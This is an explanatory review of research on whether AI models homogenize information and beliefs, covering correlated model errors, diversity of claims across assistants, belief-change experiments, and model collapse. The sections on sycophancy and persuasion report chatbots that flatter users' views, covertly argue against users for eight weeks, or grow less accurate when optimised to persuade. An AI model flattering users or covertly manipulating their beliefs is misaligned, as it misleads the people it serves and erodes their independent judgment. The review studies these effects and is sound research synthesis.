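Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues trace the concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), whose work on hiring suggests that employers who share an algorithm are less likely to hire the best applicants. If the algorithm misjudges someone, no other employer can correct the mistake. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) added that one person could be rejected everywhere, and that systems built from the same components may produce similar outcomes even if different companies sell them.

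The same argument applies to advice. Suppose three advisers each give a wrong answer to 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of questions. If they always make the same errors, all three are wrong on 20%. In an intermediate case, they all give the same answer on 39% of questions, as if they were one adviser, and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.39, about the level Kohli found.

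| Three advisers, each wrong 20% of the time | All right | Some right, some wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 62.4% | 29.3% | 8.3% |
| Identical | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% |

The advisers are equally accurate in every row, but a wrong answer is easier to catch when they are more independent. If one of three independent advisers gives a wrong answer, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two has the right one. The chance falls to about 59% with the correlation of 0.39, and to zero if the advisers are identical.

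Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some of the excluded applicants were surely unsuited to the job, but the gap between 0.3% and 20% shows that different models' rankings are not independent.

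Variety has a drawback if the alternatives are less accurate. If three independent advisers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority answer is still wrong on 10.4% of questions, so it would be better to follow a single adviser who is wrong only 5% of the time. In the hiring simulation, firms did best with the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection of models.

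Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that they all fail together. Even if no pair of the three advisers had correlated errors, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from the pairwise correlations.

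That result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model fail at once. Models can also fail on the same problem without giving the same wrong answer. If 67 models gave 67 different answers, their users would be misinformed but would not share a belief, and anyone who compared two answers would notice the conflict. Kim and colleagues' measure is therefore more relevant to homogenization.

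### Why models can look both alike and different

Wright and colleagues counted the claims in 1.7 million replies and found that the claims differed a great deal between model families, which seems to contradict all this. They suggest that using several models may increase the variety of information people get. Meta's, Google's and Alibaba's open models were slightly more like one another than like GPT-5, and all the models differed most from the web search results.

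They measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of two models' combined claims minus the average entropy of each model's own claims. This is the same remainder that links within-answer variety to total variety. With base-2 logarithms, raising 2 to the divergence gives the between-user variety for two equal audiences. For example, if two models each make ten equally common claims and share three of them, the divergence is 0.7 and the between-user variety is about 1.62.

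Both findings can be true because the studies compare different things. Suppose two assistants both attribute high rents to a shortage of homes, but one cites zoning rules in California and the other cites building costs in Germany. Their answers would count as identical in a study of main arguments, but as mostly different in a study of individual claims. A vector comparison would probably give them a high similarity score because their topic and tone match.

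Wright and colleagues confirmed that the choice of measure matters by applying the Hivemind method to their own set of replies. The effects of retrieval and model size, which were clear when they counted claims, disappeared. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the effective number of claims rose more than fivefold, but the average similarity score changed by only 0.2, which is hard to interpret.

But counting claims can exaggerate the difference between models. The samples left out many rare claims, so even two batches of replies from the same model would not match completely. Comparing two such batches would show how much of the difference between models is noise, as twin accounts did in the audits of Google.

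AI search engines can give similar answers while citing different sources. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) submitted 500 questions to the two search engines, in English and in Chinese translation. They compared the AI answers from Baidu in Chinese, Google in Chinese and Google in English, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.81, depending on the pair. But the websites that Baidu and Google cited in Chinese barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.03. Google's Chinese and English answers shared hardly more sources, so changing the language changed the sources about as much as changing the company did.

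As with Reddit Answers, the sources differed much more than the answers did. But answers with a similarity of 0.70 may still express different ideas, and the researchers compared websites across all the questions together.

An answer's main point probably matters more for belief homogenization than its supporting details. People who read the two answers about rents would know different facts but might well come to favor the same policy. The count of claims is the better guide to the range of facts known across a population.

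### Where the resemblance comes from

Jiang and colleagues say that the causes remain unclear, partly because companies keep their training methods secret. One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text. A mistake or comparison that is common on the web can then enter every company's model, even if the companies have no contact with each other.

Models may also learn from one another's output. A developer may use replies from a rival's model as training examples, or collect them unknowingly from web pages. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such synthetic data may help explain the similarities between different companies' models. If so, a popular model could influence people who never use it, through other models trained on its output.

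Some products may also be more closely connected than their users know. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Such a close match is hard to explain without some common origin, so the company's name is a poor guide to independence. In each of their datasets, company, accuracy and the other features they recorded explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models agreed on errors, so much of that variation has other causes.

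Shared search indexes could have a similar effect on assistants that use retrieval. If two rivals fetch pages from the same index, neither can use a page that it leaves out, but they may still choose different pages from it. When Grossman and colleagues gave Gemini access to Google Search, Gemini's sources had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.21 with Google's ordinary results.

### When market share is a good guide

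Market share is a good proxy for homogenization when a company's users all see much the same thing and a rival's users see something else. Ranked search comes close to this. Google's results differed little between users in the audits, and Bing's results page is mostly different from Google's, so moving users from Google to Bing would make what people see more varied.

Market share is a worse measure of how uniform answers are for AI models than for search engines. A high share may overstate uniformity because a single model can give its users different answers, and a low share may understate it because rival models can share the same main arguments and errors.

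The formula for search engines shows how large the second problem could be. The seven largest assistants offer as much variety as about 3.3 equally popular ones. If only 10% of each assistant's material were its own and they shared the rest, the variety between them would be about 1.13 (3.3^0.1). That is less than the 1.20 for Google and Bing, although the assistant market is much less concentrated. If 70% of each assistant's material were its own, the figure would be about 2.3. The lower value may be more accurate for main arguments and the higher one for detailed claims, but nobody has measured either across the assistants people use.

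A regulator who wants competition to protect the variety of information would therefore need to measure how much products overlap, as well as their market shares. It could ask every major assistant the same questions many times, then compare how much answers differ between companies with how much they differ when one company's assistant is asked repeatedly. If the two differences are about the same size, breaking up the market leader would do little to widen the range of answers people get.

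## Do people's beliefs converge on what an AI tells them?

Similar answers make people's beliefs more alike only if people accept them. Most experiments measure only whether an AI changes the average belief, but a few also allow some comparison of how far apart people end up. Those few suggest that ordinary chatbots bring people somewhat closer together on everyday decisions, but there is little sign of this in politics.

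### How one answer could reduce disagreement

When people rate their beliefs on a numerical scale, the variance, or average squared distance from the mean, measures how much they disagree. A simple model shows how an AI's answer could change it:

b′ = (1 − k)b + ka

Here b is a person's belief before reading the answer, b′ is the belief afterward, a is the position the answer supports, and k is the weight the person gives it. If k is 0.1, the person moves a tenth of the way toward the answer. Suppose half of a population rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 60:

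| What the AI answers | Beliefs afterward | Variance (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to everyone | 45 and 63 | 81 |
| Each user's own view (40 or 60) | 40 and 60 | 100 |
| Twice as far from the average as the user (30 or 70) | 39 and 61 | 121 |

In the first row, everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the same answer, which raises the average belief from 50 to 54 and reduces the variance by 19%. The variance would fall just as much if that answer were 10 or 50. It stays the same if the AI repeats each user's own belief, and rises by 21% if the AI gives each user an answer twice as far from the average as their own belief.

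A real assistant may adapt its answers only partly. If its answers to two users differ by c points for every point between their beliefs, then:

new variance = old variance × (1 − k(1 − c))²

The value of c is 0 in the first row, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. So a sycophantic model can still reduce disagreement, as long as its answers differ less than its users' beliefs do.

Random variation between answers does little to prevent convergence. If the shared answer in the first row varied randomly from person to person as much as their original beliefs did, the variance afterward would be 82 instead of 81. Each person moves only a tenth of the way toward the answer they get, so the randomness adds little variation to their beliefs.

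Differences in trust matter more. Suppose half the people on each side ignore the AI and the rest move a fifth of the way toward its answer of 90. The average weight is still 0.1, but the variance falls only from 100 to 98, because the answer also separates people who trust the AI from people who don't. If everyone had started at 50, the same answer would have created disagreement.

### One-sided summaries on a results page

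In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much a summary at the top of a results page can change opinion. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of the page by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

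| What participants saw | Average attitude (1 to 6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 3.43 | 1.59 |
| Summary of benefits | 3.81 | 1.55 |
| Summary of harms | 3.05 | 1.55 |

Each summary moved the average attitude by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Everything in the summaries was already on the page, so the effect came from selection and emphasis. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

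Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle shifted attitudes more, though on its own this difference was significant only for summaries of harms. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. These results resemble the search engine manipulation effect, except that the influence came from a paragraph of text instead of a ranking.

The standard deviations are more relevant to homogenization, and they barely changed. If the summary of benefits represented the most favorable attitude possible, a score of 6, the shift in the average implies that k was about 0.15, and the standard deviation should have fallen to about 1.35. It was 1.55, and with around 800 people in the group, chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in trust can explain some of it, but the result looks more like everyone moving by a similar amount, which changes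 the average without making their attitudes more alike. This is only an inference, because Xu and colleagues measured attitudes once, after people had seen the page, and the standard deviations combine four topics.

If half the population had seen the benefits and half the harms, the overall standard deviation would have been about 1.60, almost the same as with no summary. Opposite slants would have offset each other, as they did with search rankings.

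The experimenters chose the summaries' slant, so the study shows how people respond to a one-sided summary, not how one-sided Google's Overviews are. Participants also couldn't click on the results, but that probably matters less than it seems, since the Pew data showed that people seldom click when an Overview is present.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100%, showed them an AI response, and asked them to rate the same statements again. On opinions, the AI response supported the participant's initial view half the time. Afterward, participants agreed with the AI response in 65.2% of cases. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, while very confident ones strengthened or weakened beliefs but reversed fewer of them.

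On factual claims, people's final beliefs clustered near the two ends of the scale. This could mean that nearly everyone ended up at the same end on a given claim, which is convergence, or that people split between the two ends, which is polarization. Testing for homogenization therefore requires calculating the spread of beliefs separately for each claim.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

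Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have used a search engine, so a comparison with no AI at all is often unrealistic. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) gave 194 people either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and asked them to research a familiar debate, such as whether schools should require uniforms or whether more people should become vegetarian. Participants listed arguments for and against the proposal before and after their research.

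Search users added an average of 2.58 new arguments and chatbot users 2.77. Their scores for critical reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 2.85 and 2.82. Neither difference was statistically significant. The proportions who changed their minds were also similar:

| Change in attitude | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Became stronger | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Became weaker | 12.2% | 11.5% |
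| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

In both groups, about as many people strengthened their view as weakened or reversed it, so there is no sign that either tool pulled people toward the middle or pushed them to the extremes. But the table doesn't show whether opinions became more alike, because the people who strengthened their views might, for example, all have been on one side.

The sample was too small to rule out effects that would matter. The researchers chose its size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. A study this large would detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, the size of the effect of the summaries in Xu and colleagues' study, only about three times in ten. The data are compatible with chatbot users learning anywhere from 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to 0.8 more. Participants already knew these debates, and two-thirds of them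 lived in South Africa, so the results may not hold for unfamiliar questions or other populations.

Earlier work found larger differences. In the *Generative Echo Chamber?* experiments, chatbot users asked more one-sided questions. Melumad and Yun (2025) ran experiments with 10,462 people and found that those who learned from a language model acquired shallower knowledge than those who used web search. When participants wrote gardening advice, those who had used a language model spent less time on the task and wrote sparser, less original advice, which other people were less likely to adopt. Less original advice is a form of homogenization in people's writing, not in their beliefs.

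Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, point out that the gardening task had low stakes and didn't require anyone to weigh conflicting sources. Participants also rated their own depth of learning. Zhi, Kumar and Lee gave 393 people conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked for a reasoned essay. When given 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but when given 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents.

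The results may differ partly because a chatbot can help people who would otherwise barely have looked at the evidence, but can also replace reading that people had time to do. The second case is more worrying for the variety of beliefs, because people who read the documents themselves may notice different things in them.

### Do agreeable chatbots push people apart?

Sycophancy should prevent convergence, since a model that agrees with everyone gives no one a reason to change their mind. It might even make people's views more extreme. The most direct test of this is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in the stock market, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

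Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. They then made some of the decisions without help, and others after talking for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers compared how far apart the final choices were for people who had leaned in opposite directions.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. It still reduced the gap between the two sides from 1.03 to 0.81 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

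| Condition | Share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the user | Gap between the two sides (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

These results fit the model above. The ordinary chatbot leaned toward its users' views but still gave people on opposite sides some of the same information. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between the two sides almost unchanged, as an answer that mirrors the user would.

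The gap between the two groups is only part of the total disagreement, because people also differ from others who lean the same way. If the groups were equally large and the differences within each stayed the same, the total variance would fall by about 10%, but those differences could have grown or shrunk. Some of the measured convergence may come from three tasks that offered only two options. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall reduction was 0.13 standard deviations.

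The information the chatbot provides seems to explain much of the effect. On tasks with a right answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Beliefs also converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts or more opposing arguments, though this is only a correlation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and adjust for it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which fits that explanation.

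The researchers conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgment. The evidence supports this well for tasks with a right answer, but the gap closed about as much on tasks without one. If people who value generosity differently start sending similar amounts to strangers, it isn't obvious that any of them has made a better decision.

The experiment also measured choices more than beliefs. People's beliefs about what others would choose did move closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations. But people on each side did not become significantly more or less sure that they had been leaning in the right direction.

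Political opinions may respond differently. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The chatbots shifted attitudes mainly by presenting one-sided facts. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which would make it hard to correct for the slant.

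But the sycophantic chatbots in those experiments were deliberately made that way. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the same work, standard models had no effect on attitudes. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, agreeable chatbots worked against convergence, but ordinary chatbots didn't push people apart.

The two studies also seem to conflict on what users want. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. Both findings can be true if people enjoy some agreement but find constant agreement less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend toward greater sycophancy since 2024, so competition for users doesn't appear to be pushing companies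 toward more sycophantic chatbots, which would stop beliefs from converging.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, one interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the comparison was with an AI designed not to be sycophantic, so the result doesn't show that people would have been more conciliatory without any AI.

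Sycophancy can also keep people's beliefs different, because each person may never discover their own mistake. Suppose a puzzle asks for the rule behind a set of number sequences, and the rule is any three rising numbers. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers that rise by two" would take 8, 10, 12 as support, but it fits both rules. Only an example such as 1, 5, 20, which fits the real rule but not theirs, would reveal the error. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that if an assistant picks examples to fit a person's guess, even a perfectly rational person becomes more confident but no closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, participants who used a standard GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds.

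### Deliberate persuasion and how long it lasts

AI models can change political opinions when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. Models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.6 points for models told to use facts and evidence. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

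Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points. A company or government promoting one view could therefore use much the same arguments on everyone, which would be cheaper than tailoring them and more likely to make people's beliefs more alike. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people could end up agreeing on something false.

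A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect remained. If k fell in the same proportion, from 0.1 to about 0.04, a shared answer that initially cut the variance by 19% would leave it only 7% to 8% lower than it was originally.

These participants had agreed to a political conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. Some of its 3,160 participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

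The secret arguments opposed each participant's existing view, so they should have moved supporters and opponents of the policy closer together. If each side shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, the gap between them would have closed by only about 0.07. The effect was probably small because people rarely raise economic policy with a chatbot. The result is reassuring about hidden political persuasion, but it may not apply to subjects people often ask about, such as health or money.

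How much an AI's answers can unify opinion depends on how much people trust it. Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, the messages moved opinions on policies by 9.7 points out of 100, and labeling them as AI-written did not significantly change the effect. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

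An AI that gives everyone the same answer could still increase disagreement if only some people trust it. In the earlier example, suppose the AI answers 10 and only the people at 40 trust it. They move to 37, the others stay at 60, and the gap grows from 20 points to 23. A dominant model that half the country regards as partisan might have the same effect.

The case for convergence is stronger when an AI corrects people who hold unusual beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim talked to a model that argued against it with evidence. Their confidence in the belief fell, and it made no significant difference whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Convergence corrected errors in this study, but the same method would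 do harm if it weakened an unusual belief that later turned out to be right.

### Similar writing and similar beliefs

Some of the clearest evidence of homogenization comes from what people write with AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it heavily. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. The heavy users' essays were also more alike.

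The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, in which case their essays might have been neutral anyway. Participants who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one.

A person can also write a neutral essay without being neutral. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other group was. Someone who believes that money brings happiness may submit a balanced essay because it was easy to produce and good enough for the task.

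A second part of the study shows more clearly that texts can converge when beliefs don't. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many different directions, but the models' revisions all moved them in much the same direction, often toward support for self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when told only to fix the grammar. The students never saw these revisions, so the models cannot have changed their minds. Anyone who inferred public opinion from the revised essays would have overestimated how much people agreed.

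Writing can still influence belief. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes toward the position the suggestions favored. People also form opinions from what others publish, so if published writing falsely suggests a consensus, readers could come to share it, but the effects on writers and on readers each need their own evidence.

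Peer review is a useful test because journals and conferences ask several experts to judge the same paper, hoping they will notice different problems. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used language models to extract the criticisms from reviews and match those that described the same problem. Overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 meeting to 21.3% for the 2027 meeting.

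The practical loss was smaller than the near-doubling suggests. In 2027, a third review added 5.46 new criticisms to the first two, down from 6.12 the year before. Three reviews together contained about 19 distinct criticisms instead of 20.

AI use probably explains part of the change. When a detector flagged two reviews of the same paper as AI-written, they overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than when it flagged neither. Similar style explains little of this difference, since overlap rose by less than one point when a model polished or rewrote human reviews. But overlap also rose between reviews that the detector did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those reviewers may have asked an AI for criticisms and written them in their own words, or something else about the conference may have changed. Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the increase.

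Reviews are closer to beliefs than the essays about money are, because reviewers are supposed to stand behind their criticisms. But a reviewer who copies an AI's list of weaknesses may not have thought about most of them. Scores are a better guide to what reviewers concluded, but the evidence on scores conflicts. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-written reviews at ICLR gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews, but reviewers who hand the job to an AI may be more lenient to begin with. Gusev cites a randomized trial at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, in which allowing reviewers limited use of language models made their reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged.

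## Do dominant systems narrow what there is to find over time?

The longest experiments on AI and belief lasted a couple of months, which is too short for the web to change in response, but it could change over several years. People write new pages partly from what they find on old ones, and they tend to abandon pages that nobody visits, so a system that narrows what people find now could leave less to find later. Researchers raised this worry about search engines more than twenty years ago, and the evidence since then has mostly been more reassuring than they expected.

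### The popularity loop in search

Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically give some sites prominence at the expense of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They doubted that competition between search engines would correct this.

Google's success focused the worry on PageRank, its formula for scoring pages. PageRank gives a page a higher score if more pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (Cho and Roy, 2004) described the loop this could create. A page that many others link to ranks high, so more people find it and some of them link to it, which raises its rank further. A new page starts with no links to it, so hardly anyone sees it, however good it is.

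Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. Well-known pages would attract more links even without search engines, so these counts don't show that search was responsible. To isolate the effect of search, the researchers compared two mathematical models. In one, people discover pages only by following links at random. In the other, they discover pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity, and a new page takes 60 times as long to become popular.

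*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) checked this kind of prediction against the traffic of 28,164 websites. If people only followed links, a site's traffic should be proportional to the number of links to it. If they relied on a search engine that ranks by popularity, traffic should rise much faster, roughly as the number of links to the power of 1.8. Actual traffic rose more slowly than either model predicted, with a power close to 0.8 over much of the range.

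| | Traffic to a site with ten times as many links |
|---|---|
| Prediction if people only follow links | 10 times as much |
| Prediction if people only use search | about 63 times as much |
| Observed | about 6 times as much |

The search model failed because it treated the web as one long list with the same page at the top for everybody. Real queries match only a small part of the web. Someone who searches for how to repair an old accordion gets pages about accordions, and the millions of links to Amazon's home page make no difference. The length of the list also matters. If clicks fall with rank to the power of 1.6, as they did in the researchers' data, the first page in a list of a million would get about four billion times as many clicks as the last, but in a list of ten it would get only about 40 times as many. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues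 (2006) gave their model result lists of realistic lengths, based on 200,000 real queries, and it reproduced the observed traffic closely.

The traffic figures came from people who had installed one browser toolbar, and they included visits that didn't start with a search. They also cover only one period, so they can't show whether traffic was becoming more or less concentrated. But if the loop had been as strong as predicted, the most popular sites should have had far more traffic than they did.

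The finding is less reassuring for questions that many people ask in the same words. Varied queries spread attention across subjects, but popular pages still come first in each list of results. People who search for "rent control" may keep visiting the same few sites, even if accordion repairers find a little-known page about their work.

### Did online access narrow science?

Researchers can also test for narrowing with citations, which record the earlier work a paper draws on. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) compared citations with the online availability of journals, using a database of 34 million articles. As more journal issues came online, researchers cited more recent articles and fewer articles overall, and more of their citations went to the same articles. Evans suggested that online searching and hyperlinks lead researchers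 quickly to the prevailing opinion, which may speed up consensus but narrow the range of ideas they build on.

Other researchers soon challenged this. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) found that citations had become more widely spread on all three measures of concentration it used, including the share of papers that received any citations. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) disputes the finding about recent articles. It found that in most fields, the share of citations going to older work grew faster during the years when large numbers of articles came online.

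Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. Evans studied how citations changed as journals came online, while Larivière and colleagues followed the literature as a whole. Online access may have pushed researchers toward the same articles while other changes outweighed that effect. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that concentration fell mainly because fewer articles went uncited, a change they attribute to the growing importance of Asia and Europe in research. The critics therefore have good evidence that science as a whole did not narrow, but weaker evidence that online search had no narrowing effect.

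### The loops that AI answers add

A search engine can affect which pages people read and link to. Unlike a search engine, a language model writes pages itself, and later models may learn from them.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains the danger with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose odds match those rolls. Any number that never came up can never come up again. Ten rolls miss about one of the six numbers on average, and repeating the process removes more. Rare ideas can disappear in the same way when a model learns from a sample of an earlier model's text. Ilia Shumailov and others found this "model collapse" in experiments that repeatedly trained models on their own output. How far it goes in practice depends on the training data, and including human text can prevent it under some conditions.

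An AI system that uses retrieval can be affected sooner, because it can fetch a new page without being retrained. Druck and Smith simulated this with 1,019 questions, which they adapted from Google search keywords or wrote themselves. The starting sources were web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering those questions. A model answered each question ten times. The researchers then had it expand one or more answers into articles, added the articles to its sources or replaced the original pages with them, and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

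One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" At first, the ten answers named different streamers. After five rounds in which the researchers replaced one source at a time, all ten named the same ones. When the researchers repeated the simulation, the answers converged on different streamers, so the consensus depended partly on chance.

The design made collapse likely, because every new article came from the same model's answer to the same question. The models also cited their own articles disproportionately, even when the researchers controlled for quality. On the real web, an article by ChatGPT has to compete with new work by people and other models.

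However, AI-written pages are already common among the sources. *AI Search Collapse*, from Graphite, the company where Druck and Smith work, reports that a detector classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions were requests for comparisons of products, places or other named things, which marketers have a reason to write about. For the other questions, the share rose from 20.6% to 27.5%. Detectors make mistakes, and an article by another model may not have the same effect as one by ChatGPT.

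The supply of human writing could also shrink. A website funded by advertising earns less if people read an AI's summary instead of visiting, and in the Pew data, people clicked less often when an Overview was present. Publishers that stay in business can still withhold their work from an AI system, as the 21 well-known ones missing from Gemini's sources did.

When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. A gardener who discovers why her tomatoes died might explain it on a forum, but if an AI tells her what to do, she has less reason to investigate. In the mathematical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people investigating less can gradually destroy a society's shared general knowledge, although better ways of pooling what people learn make that less likely.

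*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but points out that the collapse depends on how much AI reduces people's effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. Their model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

People might notice that AI leaves out valuable ideas and go looking for them elsewhere. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, built a simulation to find out when this would be enough to prevent narrowing. The 2024 preprint by Peterson sets out how it works:

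1. Everything there is to know forms a bell-shaped curve. Common ideas are in the middle and rare ones are in the two tails.
2. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, use AI or do nothing. Traditional learning draws an idea from the whole curve. AI is cheaper but draws only from the middle.
3. People earn a reward if their idea brings public knowledge closer to the true curve. Some people gain more from this than others. They can't know the reward in advance, so they estimate it from earlier rounds.
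4. Public knowledge is a curve based on the 100 most recent ideas, whichever way people learned them.
5. Every ten rounds, a new generation mistakes the public knowledge it inherits for the full range of what there is to know, and searches only within that range.

The people who expect to gain least from an unusual idea are the first to choose AI, because its lower price matters more to them. Their ideas all come from the middle, so the tails of public knowledge become thinner. Rare ideas then become more valuable, because each one moves public knowledge further toward the truth. If people notice the higher rewards quickly, some return to traditional learning and the tails partly recover. If they notice slowly, public knowledge narrows further.

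Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional learning, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. The study's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. The preprint gives 3.2 times for the 50% discount, but the distances it reports imply about 4.4.

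These numbers depend heavily on how much AI leaves out. In the default version, AI never returns an idea more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes over 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which excludes about 5%, the effect was minimal. Real models probably differ a good deal in how much they leave out, and retrieval seems to give them access to more of the tails.

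The generations matter just as much, because without them people lose some of the tails but the loss doesn't get worse over time. Peterson suggests that the generations could also represent AI systems that summarize one another's output, in which case the narrowing might take much less than a human lifetime. But the simulation assumes that each generation forgets how much it is missing, so it doesn't test whether real people would.

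In the model, every narrowing is also a move away from the truth, because the true curve includes the tails by definition. But some ideas are rare because they are wrong, and losing those would do little harm.

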